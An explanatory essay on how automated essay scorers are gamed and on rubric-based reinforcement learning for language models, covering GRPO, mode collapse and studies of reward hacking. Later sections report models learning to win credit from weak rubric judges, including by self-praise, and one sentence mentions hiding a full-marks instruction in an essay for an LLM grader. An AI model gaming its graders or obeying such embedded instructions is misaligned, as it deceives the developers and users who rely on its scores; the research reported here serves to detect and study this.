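The SAT's scoring rules also let students invent evidence safely, because graders were not supposed to take off points for factual errors. One sample essay with a perfect 6 described two shots at Fort Sumter in late 1862 as the start of the Civil War, which actually began with a 33-hour bombardment in 1861. College Board officials told Winerip that they didn't want nervous students to get stuck on a missing date. The rule is reasonable for a student who forgets a date, but it also let students make up whole examples without losing points. Perelman advised test takers to write as much as possible and include lots of facts, "even if they're made up."

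### Fooling a scoring engine

Developers train automated essay scoring engines, like the one that grades the online ACT, on essays that people have already scored. The software measures features of each essay, such as grammatical errors, the length and rarity of words, and the number and length of paragraphs. A statistical procedure then finds the weights for these features that best reproduce the human scores. The engine can't directly measure whether an argument makes sense, so it relies on features that tend to accompany good arguments.

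ETS invited people to try to fool its own essay-scoring engine, e-rater. *Stumping e-rater®* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) reports that the 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it searched for. They then answered prompts from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, trying to get e-rater to score some essays too high and others too low. Two trained readers also scored the 63 essays without knowing what each writer had intended.

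| | Two human readers | e-rater and a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score | 52% | About 34% |
| Scored within one point | 92% | About 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

The writers found it much easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. They succeeded with 26 of the 30 essays they expected e-rater to overrate, but with only 10 of the 24 they expected it to underrate. E-rater scored eight of the 26 overrated essays at least two points above the human average on the six-point scale. Repeating the same paragraphs several times worked best, but rambling or missing the point in complex sentences full of relevant vocabulary also worked. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, the underrated essays included some with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

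E-rater does well on ordinary essays. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, tested a later version on GRE essays by real test takers. On one of the two tasks, its scores correlated with a human reader's at 0.79, compared with 0.74 between two human readers. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those from the contest, because ETS had improved the engine in between. But they suggest why agreement on ordinary essays is a poor guide to how an engine will score essays written to game it. The engine learns its weights from essays by people who were mostly trying to write well, and long words and full paragraphs may stop being signs of good writing once people add them to raise their scores.

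Attali and colleagues also found that measuring topic-specific vocabulary barely improved the engine's predictions. They concluded that human graders had not given content much weight either, but two measures of vocabulary are too crude a test of content to show that. The measures may have missed whatever the graders noticed.

### The BABEL Generator

ETS added filters for repetition and off-topic essays, and began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which turns up to three keywords into pages of nonsense with roughly correct grammar. One of its essays includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

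*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes submitting computer-generated nonsense essays to ETS's online practice version of the GRE. Of the 38 that received ordinary scores, 16 got the maximum of 6 and none scored below 4. Length also helped, as all but two of the top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, just under the engine's limit of 1,000.

ETS's researchers confirmed the problem on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays and ran them through the 2014 version of e-rater. Most got a 4 or a 5, and none set off the engine's existing warnings. The researchers then trained a second program to recognize BABEL essays from the same features e-rater uses for scoring. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. Among 434,656 essays from real exams, it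 flagged fewer than 100, and human graders had given nearly all of those the lowest scores or judged them unscorable.

The same features gave BABEL essays high scores and allowed a detector to identify them perfectly. The scoring formula adds credit for rare words even when an essay has more of them than any real student would use. The detector was trained to separate BABEL essays from real ones, and BABEL's vocabulary was so extreme that it did not overlap with the vocabulary of real essays.

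A student who uses a moderate number of memorized long words would therefore probably get past the detector. Perelman similarly objects that nobody can run BABEL during an exam, so ETS had solved a problem that did not exist, while students could still memorize rare words and pad their essays. ETS has some evidence that adding a few such words doesn't help much. In an earlier experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 percent of the essays kept the same score. Perelman replies that 5 percent of a 200-word essay is only ten words. A well-coached student could use more rare words than that, but far fewer than BABEL does, and neither experiment tested that range.

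### Memorized shells

Students can also memorize shell text, which consists of whole sentences that fit almost any topic, with gaps for the details. TOEFL Resources' *a few more e rater notes*, a blog post by a teacher who prepares students for the TOEFL English test, gives an example. The student assumes that nearly any position can be defended on health grounds, and memorizes an opening sentence for the first body paragraph saying that ____ is good for our physical condition. Unlike a taught template, which supplies the plan of an essay, a shell also supplies much of the wording. If many students from one coaching school learn the same shell, their essays will share whole sentences.

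The main statistical hint that memorized shells raise scores is a gap between human graders and e-rater, an automated scoring engine. *Evaluation of the e-rater® Scoring Engine for the GRE® Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) found that e-rater scored test takers in China higher than human graders did, by as much as 0.60 standard deviations on one of the two tasks. ETS researchers quoted by Perelman suggest this is because coaching schools in mainland China have students memorize large chunks of text. Human graders may recognize this text as slightly off topic, but e-rater gives it credit for being grammatical and well organized.

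Another plausible explanation is that Mandarin speakers make many errors with "a" and "the" that human graders notice and e-rater misses. Mandarin has no articles, and Perelman cites research in which ETS's software caught only about 40 percent of article errors. Either cause would produce the same gap in scores. The engine also scored African American test takers lower than human graders did, by up to 0.18 standard deviations on the other task, so human and machine scores can differ for reasons unrelated to gaming. To show that memorization was responsible, researchers would have to find the same passages in different students' essays and then check whether those essays account for the gap.

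ETS protected GRE scores by using e-rater, its automated scoring program, only to check the human grader. If the two scores were within half a point of each other, ETS used the human score. Otherwise a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, so a test taker who fooled only the program gained nothing. The rule also cost less than having two people read every essay, since ETS expected only 41 to 47 percent of essays to need a second human reading.

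A human check is less useful against a memorized shell that happens to suit the topic. The rubric tells graders to judge each essay on its own, and it probably has no criterion for text they have already seen in another essay. ETS therefore also changed the questions. Two people might see the same argument, but one would be asked to examine its unstated assumptions and the other to say what evidence would help evaluate it. These variations should make a generic answer less useful. In a trial with 17,356 usable responses, e-rater agreed with human graders about as well as before, but the trial did not measure whether students used less memorized text.

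The detector may be catching some memorized answers by accident. One essay flagged as a possible BABEL essay is a badly garbled summary of a passage about an invasive flatworm. It calls the reading section the "perusing" section and says the worm has no "characteristic predators", presumably meaning natural predators. Somebody seems to have disguised an existing answer by swapping in synonyms, although Cahill and colleagues don't suggest this.

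### Score inflation

The psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative measure to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The law describes a tendency, so it can't be used to predict how large the distortion will be in a particular case.

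For test scores, researchers can estimate the distortion by subtraction:

score inflation = gain on the high-stakes test − gain on an independent test of the same ability

If a state's scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations on its own test and by 0.1 on a test that nobody prepared for, inflation is 0.4, or four fifths of the reported gain. This calculation counts the effects of both narrow coaching and gaming as inflation, because neither helps much on an unfamiliar test.

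*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) made this kind of comparison in a large, poor urban district. Until 1986 the district's third graders took a commercial multiple-choice test, which the paper calls Test C. The district then switched to a similar one, Test B. Scores were in grade equivalents, so 3.7 is typical of a student seven months into third grade. In mathematics the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C and 3.7 in the first year of Test B. By 1990 the median had risen back to 4.3.

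That year the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 students in 36 of the district's schools. The median was 3.83, or 3.7 after they adjusted it to be comparable with Test B. The median school therefore scored 3.7 on one unfamiliar test in 1987 and 3.7 on another in 1990. If the two tests are equivalent, real achievement did not change, and the whole gain of 0.6, about six months of schooling, was inflation. This estimate is rough because a proper comparison would need scores from the same independent test in both years.

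Students might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count, so the researchers gave another group a second version of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. Their scores were within a month of their official results, so low effort probably doesn't explain the gap. The result also suggests that students had not just memorized answers to particular questions. They could do the kind of mathematics on Test B, but much of their skill did not carry over to Test C, so the gap looks more like a result of narrow coaching than of gaming.

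In reading, by contrast, the median score on Test B rose by only a month between 1987 and 1990. The median scores on the two tests were almost the same in 1990, so high stakes had not inflated scores in every subject.

In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps objects that the evidence for score inflation is thin and leans on this study, which names neither the district nor the tests. The complaint is fair because outsiders can't check the results, although the district had agreed to take part only if it stayed anonymous. The study also covers multiple-choice tests in a single grade, so it is a better guide to detecting inflation than to how much to expect in essay scores.

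Kentucky's state assessment was closer to a test of rubrics, because it included writing portfolios. According to Education Week, teachers stood to share millions of dollars in bonuses if their schools improved, and schools that did not could face sanctions. Scores rose quickly, and *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools. In 1998, RAND's Koretz and Barron examined how much of this was learning, and some of the gains did not appear on other tests. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

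Kentucky also shows that the independent test can mislead. The state's fourth-grade reading average on NAEP rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, which appears to confirm that students had improved. But over the same period, the share of the sample left out because of a disability or limited English rose from 3.9 to 8.9 percent, according to NCES, the federal education statistics agency. If these students would have scored below average, leaving out more of them raised the state's average without anyone reading better.

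A similar check on essay scores would need both a new topic and a new kind of task. If students have practiced persuasive essays for a year, a second persuasive prompt is more like the other version of Test B than like Test C.

### After language models

By the time ETS patented its method for detecting BABEL essays in December 2023, students could get fluent text from a chatbot, which makes shells harder to catch. A coaching school that gives everyone the same paragraph produces essays with matching sentences, but a language model can write a different shell for each student. It can also supply the surface polish that scoring engines reward. In *AI-generated Essays*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) found limitations in how e-rater handles essays that AI wrote or heavily influenced, and called for new features to capture deeper thinking.

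Some tests have given software more responsibility than the GRE did. Texas began using an automated engine to score most written answers on its state tests in the 2023-24 school year, with people rescoring a portion of them. If people rescore only the answers that the engine scores with low confidence, they may miss the ones it overrates with high confidence. Rescoring a random sample as well would show how often this happens, although a sample of a few thousand could easily miss a trick that only one coaching school teaches.

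A language model that grades essays should be harder to fool with nonsense, because it can usually detect when an essay links unrelated things, such as pendulums and remuneration. Some older tricks may still work. Researchers have found that language-model judges often favor longer answers, and a judge that can't look things up may accept an invented statistic. Students can also try hiding an instruction in the essay that tells the grader to award full marks, which was useless against e-rater.

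A good way to test a language model as a grader would be to repeat the ETS contest, telling skilled writers how the model works and measuring how far they can push its scores above those of careful readers. This would be a better test than checking whether the model agrees with human graders on ordinary essays, because e-rater had high agreement too and could still be fooled. Testing programs would need to repeat the contest whenever they changed the model or its instructions, since a new version might be open to tricks that hadn't worked before.

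## How rubric rewards train a language model and why they could narrow it

When developers use rubric scores to train a language model, the model may write a million answers for the same grader.

### One training step

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

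A stronger model turned that reference answer into a rubric with seven weighted criteria. The table omits the seventh, which subtracts one point for giving the full dose without mentioning the risk.

In the training step, the policy (the model being trained) first answers the question several times. Its answers differ because it chooses each piece of text partly at random. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, but the example here uses four invented ones.

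| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the arithmetic | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
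| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.47 | −0.92 | +0.38 | −0.92 |

A second model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The rubric reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earns:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Answer C earns 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Answer B includes all the arithmetic but then recommends giving the man 780 mEq at once, while D recommends the safe dose without showing where it came from. A doctor would surely prefer D, but both earn 11 points, and the omitted criterion would separate them by only one point.

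The last part of the step changes the policy. Gunjal and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

The mean here is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.21. GRPO makes the text of answer A much more probable, C slightly more probable, and B and D less probable. It limits how far one update can go. C benefits only because B and D were worse. In a group of better answers, the same text with the same reward could have had a negative advantage. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that a group has no effect on the policy if every answer in it gets the same score, even a perfect one.

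Gunjal and colleagues also tried a more holistic version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the weights. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than a separate rubric for each question.

### Why developers use rubrics

Developers have less need of a rubric when software can check an answer, as in mathematics and programming. Wolfe says in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that such checks are harder to exploit than the learned reward models developers traditionally used. A reward model trained on people's preferences can score essays and medical advice, but Gunjal and colleagues say it tends to pick up superficial habits, such as favoring long answers. A rubric at least breaks the judgment into questions that a person can read and correct.

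Gunjal and colleagues report substantial gains from training with rubrics. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, a model trained with their best method scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7 percent. The HealthBench gain is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and the final test. The GPQA-Diamond questions have fixed answers, so that gain doesn't depend on how a judge scores answers.

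*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) used a newer judge for its final tests than for training. In those tests, GRPO with rubric rewards raised the scores of four small models by an average of 5.9 percentage points on medical questions and 4.5 on science. Better rubrics also seem to help. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model trained on improved rubrics beat one trained on the strongest alternative at every checkpoint, although this experiment again used one judge throughout.

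Researchers have extended the method to writing. *Writer-R1* (2026) reports that rubric rewards improved a small model's scores on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) uses the same reward formula and a rubric-guided grader to train a second rubric-guided grader, which scores essays and writes feedback on them.

It is harder to tell how much the largest developers rely on rubrics. In 2024 OpenAI described rule-based rewards for safety training, in which a model checks yes-or-no statements about an answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts these as rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues write that rubric training is "increasingly becoming the default recipe" for open-ended tasks. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, so they are well placed to know but also have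 an interest in the method's success.

### How a small score gap changes the output

Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that a policy chasing rewards doesn't forget how to write. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the policy's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. Training then tries to maximize

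average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That requires every answer to have the same value of

reward − β × log(new probability / original probability)

because if one answer had a higher value than the rest, the policy would gain by producing it more often. Solving for the new probability gives

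new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the sum over all answers makes the probabilities add up to 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to explain mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on a few of the answers it could give. A difference in reward produces an exponential difference in probability.

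Suppose a model writes persuasive essays in ten forms, each 10 percent of the time. One form puts the thesis first and gives three reasons, while another tells a story and reaches its claim at the end. The rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one of them asks for a thesis in the first paragraph. The thesis-first form meets nine criteria and scores 0.9, while the other nine forms meet eight and score 0.8.

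| Penalty strength β | Share of the favored form | Share of each other form | Average reward | Chance that two essays have the same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 0.81 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 8.5% | 0.82 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 6.1% | 0.85 | 24% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.6% | 0.89 | 89% |

At β = 0.05, the favored form becomes exp(0.1 / 0.05), or about 7.4, times as likely as any other, and makes up about 45% of the output. At β = 0.02, the ratio is about 148 and the share is about 94%, even though the criterion that favors this form is only a tenth of the rubric. A developer who looked only at the reward would see it improve from 0.81 to 0.89 and would see no sign of a problem.

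The developer may want some of this narrowing, since answers to the same question shouldn't recommend ten different doses of bicarbonate. Narrowing is a problem when the ten forms are equally good by a standard that the rubric omits, or when the gap of 0.1 reflects only the judge's taste.

If all ten forms had scored 0.8, the formula would have left the mix unchanged. A rubric can therefore preserve variety without rewarding it, as long as it gives every form the same score. Crude rubrics have an advantage here because they produce more ties. But developers have a reason to add criteria that break those ties. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, a model trained on full rubrics scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench, against 34.9 percent for one trained only on the essential criteria.

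Because the original probability also counts, a form that was rare before training stays rare unless its reward is higher. If the model originally wrote stories one time in a hundred and the rubric scored every form equally, the trained model would still write them one time in a hundred. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, a model that could produce every form before training keeps some chance of producing each one. But at β = 0.02, a reader would see each of the other forms only about once in 157 essays.

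Developers often use a weak penalty or none. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty coefficient at 0.04. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss values as low as 0.001, at which a score gap of 0.1 between two forms effectively leaves only the higher-scoring one. *AgentMath* (2025) dropped the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) switched it off in its rubric training. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest possible average reward writes only in the top-scoring form. Training may stop long before reaching that policy, so how much variety survives depends partly on the number of updates.

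### What GRPO does to tiny differences

The worked example understates the pressure in one respect, because it uses the raw rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group has ten essays, one in each form, and the favored essay scores 0.9 while the others score 0.8, the mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.03. The favored essay then has an advantage of +3 and the others have −0.33. If the favored essay scored 0.801 instead, the standard deviation would fall to 0.0003, but the advantages would be the same. When a group contains only two different scores, the size of the gap has no effect on the update.

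This also weakens the KL penalty. Dividing the rewards by 0.03 makes every gap between rewards about 33 times larger, which has the same effect on the optimal-policy formula as cutting β from 0.04 to 0.0012. A developer therefore can't judge how strong a penalty is from β alone. The formula doesn't predict exactly where training would end up, because the standard deviation changes as the policy does.

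Yes-or-no rubrics seldom produce score gaps as small as 0.001. A more realistic case is a group of 16 answers that get identical verdicts, except that one also meets an optional criterion. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of the square root of 15, or about 3.9, whether the criterion has a weight of 2 or 5. The weights matter only when the answers also differ on something else. If the judge gave the extra credit by mistake, the answer still gets the same advantage.

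*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation is useful when most of the variation reflects true quality, but it magnifies noise when the answers are almost equally good. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a similar result. The problem isn't always severe in practice. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, an item that one of 40 people named could earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 named, but the paper treats this as a worst case.

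Experiments suggest that the division does some harm. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events with and without it. The division made the model's probabilities too extreme, though its top choice was right about as often as without it. When Li and colleagues removed the division from GRPO training on general requests, both quality and variety improved. The average number of distinct answers to a prompt rose from 2.08 to 2.28, still far below the 5.28 before training. Although their rewards came from a learned reward model instead of a rubric, the small recovery makes it unlikely that the division was the main cause of the lost variety.

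### Collapse among equally good answers

The optimal-policy formula describes where training with a penalty should end up. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how a policy changes along the way, and find that even equally good answers can drift apart. They consider a simplified policy that chooses between a few outcomes and gradually changes to raise its average reward. For any two outcomes i and j,

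rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, here simply its reward minus the average reward. Common outcomes come up more often in training, so they receive more of the total push.

For example, suppose a policy writes a thesis-first essay 30 percent of the time, a story 20 percent of the time, and a rambling essay 50 percent of the time. The first two score 0.9 and the third scores 0.7. The average is 0.8, so both good forms have an advantage of 0.1. But the thesis-first form gets a push of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, while the story gets only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If we follow the equation until rambling essays fall to 5 percent, the thesis-first form ends up with about 69 percent and the story with about 26. If training had replaced rambling essays with the two good forms in their original proportions, the shares would have been 57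 and 38 percent.

Sinha and colleagues say collapse doesn't depend on unequal rewards, but their equation needs the qualification that some answers must score worse than others. If every form in the example scored 0.9, every advantage would be zero and the rewards wouldn't change the model. The drift slows as worse answers become rare. Random sampling can also favor one form, because one that happens to do well in a few groups becomes more common in the next ones.

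Their claim that the result holds regardless of a KL penalty is also too strong. A penalty changes what the policy maximizes, and the optimal policy under that penalty keeps equally scored forms in their original ratio. However, a weak penalty pulls the policy only weakly back toward that ratio, and training may stop before the pull has much effect.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid with two destinations that earned the same reward. It could reach the first by 35 paths and the second by 7. Trained with GRPO, the agent soon went to the first almost every time, even though it had found both early in training and received a bonus for varied actions. Conventional essays may have a similar advantage over unusual ones if a model has more ways of writing them.

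Sinha and colleagues also trained language models on problems with several correct answers, this time with a KL penalty. On one set of problems about cause and effect, the GRPO model found 16 percent of the correct answers. With the same number of attempts, a model whose training canceled the advantage of common answers found 44 percent. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with four equally rewarded regions, in which GRPO put all its output in one. None of these tests used rubrics or essays, and the two papers share authors, so the results are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is in ordinary rubric training.

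### A class of students and one model

Training a model on a rubric differs from teaching students to one, and most of the differences make narrowing more likely for the model. One difference is the number of writers. A class of 30 students can still produce varied essays when each student always uses one favorite form, but if a single model settles on a favorite form, everyone who asks it for an essay is likely to get that form.

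Language models can also get far more practice than students. The eighth graders in the California experiment wrote only three essays. In Rezaei and colleagues' medical training run, the policy answered 12,519 questions 16 times each on each of five passes, producing about a million graded answers. Those answers fed into only hundreds of updates, but even a slight preference in the grading can show up consistently across that many answers.

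Diederich's readers disagreed so much that a student who had learned to please one of them would often have disappointed the next, but a language model usually has the same judge throughout its training. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found only moderate agreement between two language-model judges on individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.53, which suggests that some of what any single judge rewards is peculiar to it. A judge may also grade the same answer differently a second time. Such random inconsistency largely cancels out over a million answers, but a lasting preference does not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests for models that exploit such preferences.

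The comparison with students fails on one point, because students can usually check their drafts against the rubric, while a model in training normally sees only the question. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues), the judge also uses background material that the model never sees. The model is therefore more like the teachers who studied returned papers for "the rubric underneath the rubric", except that it learns from far more graded work.

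Not seeing the rubric limits what a model can learn. When Rezaei and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt, untrained models' scores rose by 31 to 46 percentage points. GRPO training without the rubric in the prompt added only about 2 to 10 points on questions from the same collection, though the gains aren't exactly comparable because the base scores differed. A new question doesn't reveal that its rubric requires 150 mEq. The model can learn more medicine, or habits that satisfy many different rubrics, such as covering more points in every answer. These habits are the more worrying source of sameness because they can spread to questions outside the training set.

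Rubrics for models are also usually specific to one question, unlike NAEP's general guide. This should reduce the pressure to answer every question in the same way, but it can increase the pressure to answer each question in one particular way. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric gives 5 of its 22 points for a dose taken from one reference answer, so a different but medically sound plan would lose those points. If a developer built an essay rubric from one reference essay, the rubric could reward that essay's particular argument.

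Some explanations for narrowing in classrooms don't apply to language models. Amabile thought that expecting to be judged undermines people's interest in a task, but GRPO's calculations don't depend on interest. A model also has no worried teacher drilling it in the five-paragraph essay. But a student who writes a formulaic essay for a test can still write a strange story at home, whereas training changes the same model that people use for everything else. The model may still write a strange story when asked, because GRPO's formula applies separately to each prompt.

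A developer can also undo the training by going back to a saved copy of the original model. That copy makes a controlled comparison easy, because researchers can give both versions the same prompt a thousand times and compare the answers. An eighth grader who has seen a rubric can't write the same essay again without that knowledge.

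## Whether models game the rubrics they are trained on

A model can raise its rubric score in two ways without giving better answers. It can get credit for criteria it hasn't met, much as BABEL essays received high scores from e-rater. Or it can meet the criteria while getting worse at something the criteria leave out. Machine-learning researchers call both "reward hacking". Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the two.

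### Credit for criteria the model has not met

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, in one run and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers with the same rubrics. The panel had no part in the training, so the model could not have learned its quirks.

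Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge has begun to credit criteria worth 20 points, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65 percent. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

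The rate could rise without growing exploitation if the model ran out of real improvements to make, so the scores are more convincing evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training score kept climbing, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 halfway through and then slipped to 0.36. This widening gap is the machine equivalent of score inflation. The model's score on the HealthBench medical test also peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its figures give a fifth). With the strong judge, the HealthBench score kept nearly all of its gain.

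The two judges looked more alike before training. On the original model's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as the strong one, and three to four times as many science criteria. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that training magnifies a judge's weaknesses. Agreement on ordinary answers may therefore be as poor a guide here as it was for e-rater.

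Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, and had a smaller model sort the descriptions. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer never stated, like Rezaei and Lovorn's graders, who gave points for citations that weren't there. In the other 29 percent, the answer made a related claim or just mentioned the right topic, which also earned points from e-rater. The mix was nearly the same for both judges, though the better judge made fewer mistakes.

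Checking every answer with three expensive models is often impractical, so the researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the model write an answer, and then measured how much less probable that answer became under the model when they removed the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's score never indicated that training should stop.

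The study did each of these runs only once, so it can't show how much the results depend on chance. But larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak medical judge in the same way, with exploitation rates also rising by about 25 points.

### When gaming starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which quirks a judge has or when the model discovers them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced the quirks themselves. Their system, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an answer's reward whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature. An answer with the feature that the ordinary judge scores at 0.5 then earns as much as an answer without it scored at 1.0.

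The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in eight settings. The table shows the training step at which gaming began, defined as the point where the bonus had clearly made the reward diverge from the ordinary score and the feature had become common in top-scoring answers.

| Planted preference | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
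| Blessing phrases | No gaming | 68 |
| A fixed format | 301 | No gaming |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. Answers with the favored words were about as likely to succeed as answers without them, so ordinary training did little to discourage the words. Answers containing self-praise had only about half the odds of success of those without it, so training discouraged self-praise before the model found the bonus. By the same logic, a student is more likely to discover that a teacher favors long words if good essays tend to contain them anyway.

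Six cases are too few to establish this. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model never exploited two of the preferences because it hardly ever produced the features they rewarded by chance, and such rarity might also have delayed self-praise. The planted bonus is also probably larger than most real quirks, although the order of discovery held when the researchers made it smaller. Still, a researcher who stopped at step 300 would have missed the self-praise.

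Gaming lowered scores, but not always enough to cancel the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted preference. After training with a planted preference, it scored 44.4 when the preference was for particular words and 36.1 when it was for self-praise.

### Correct credit for a worse answer

Even a perfect judge can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting answers as satisfying a rubric's literal wording while violating its intended meaning. The eighth graders did much the same when they tacked a moral onto their journey stories.

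To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the question's rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't have the rubric. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

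| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The paper calls these judges "rubric-free", but they had a general scoring guide, which described the first five qualities in the table. It based the correctness rating on the number of errors, so an answer that makes three times as many claims gets a lower rating even if the same share of them is wrong. Under the guide, a long list with several errors should also score below a short, accurate answer, which is a sensible standard for medical advice. But the result reflects a conflict between two scoring guides, one of which penalizes what the other had encouraged.

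The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker pattern to HealthBench's rubrics, which put more weight on avoiding faults. But the rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in the overall rating, because they tested the same trained model and the judges who gave this rating never saw HealthBench's rubrics. The smaller drop was probably due to the questions themselves.

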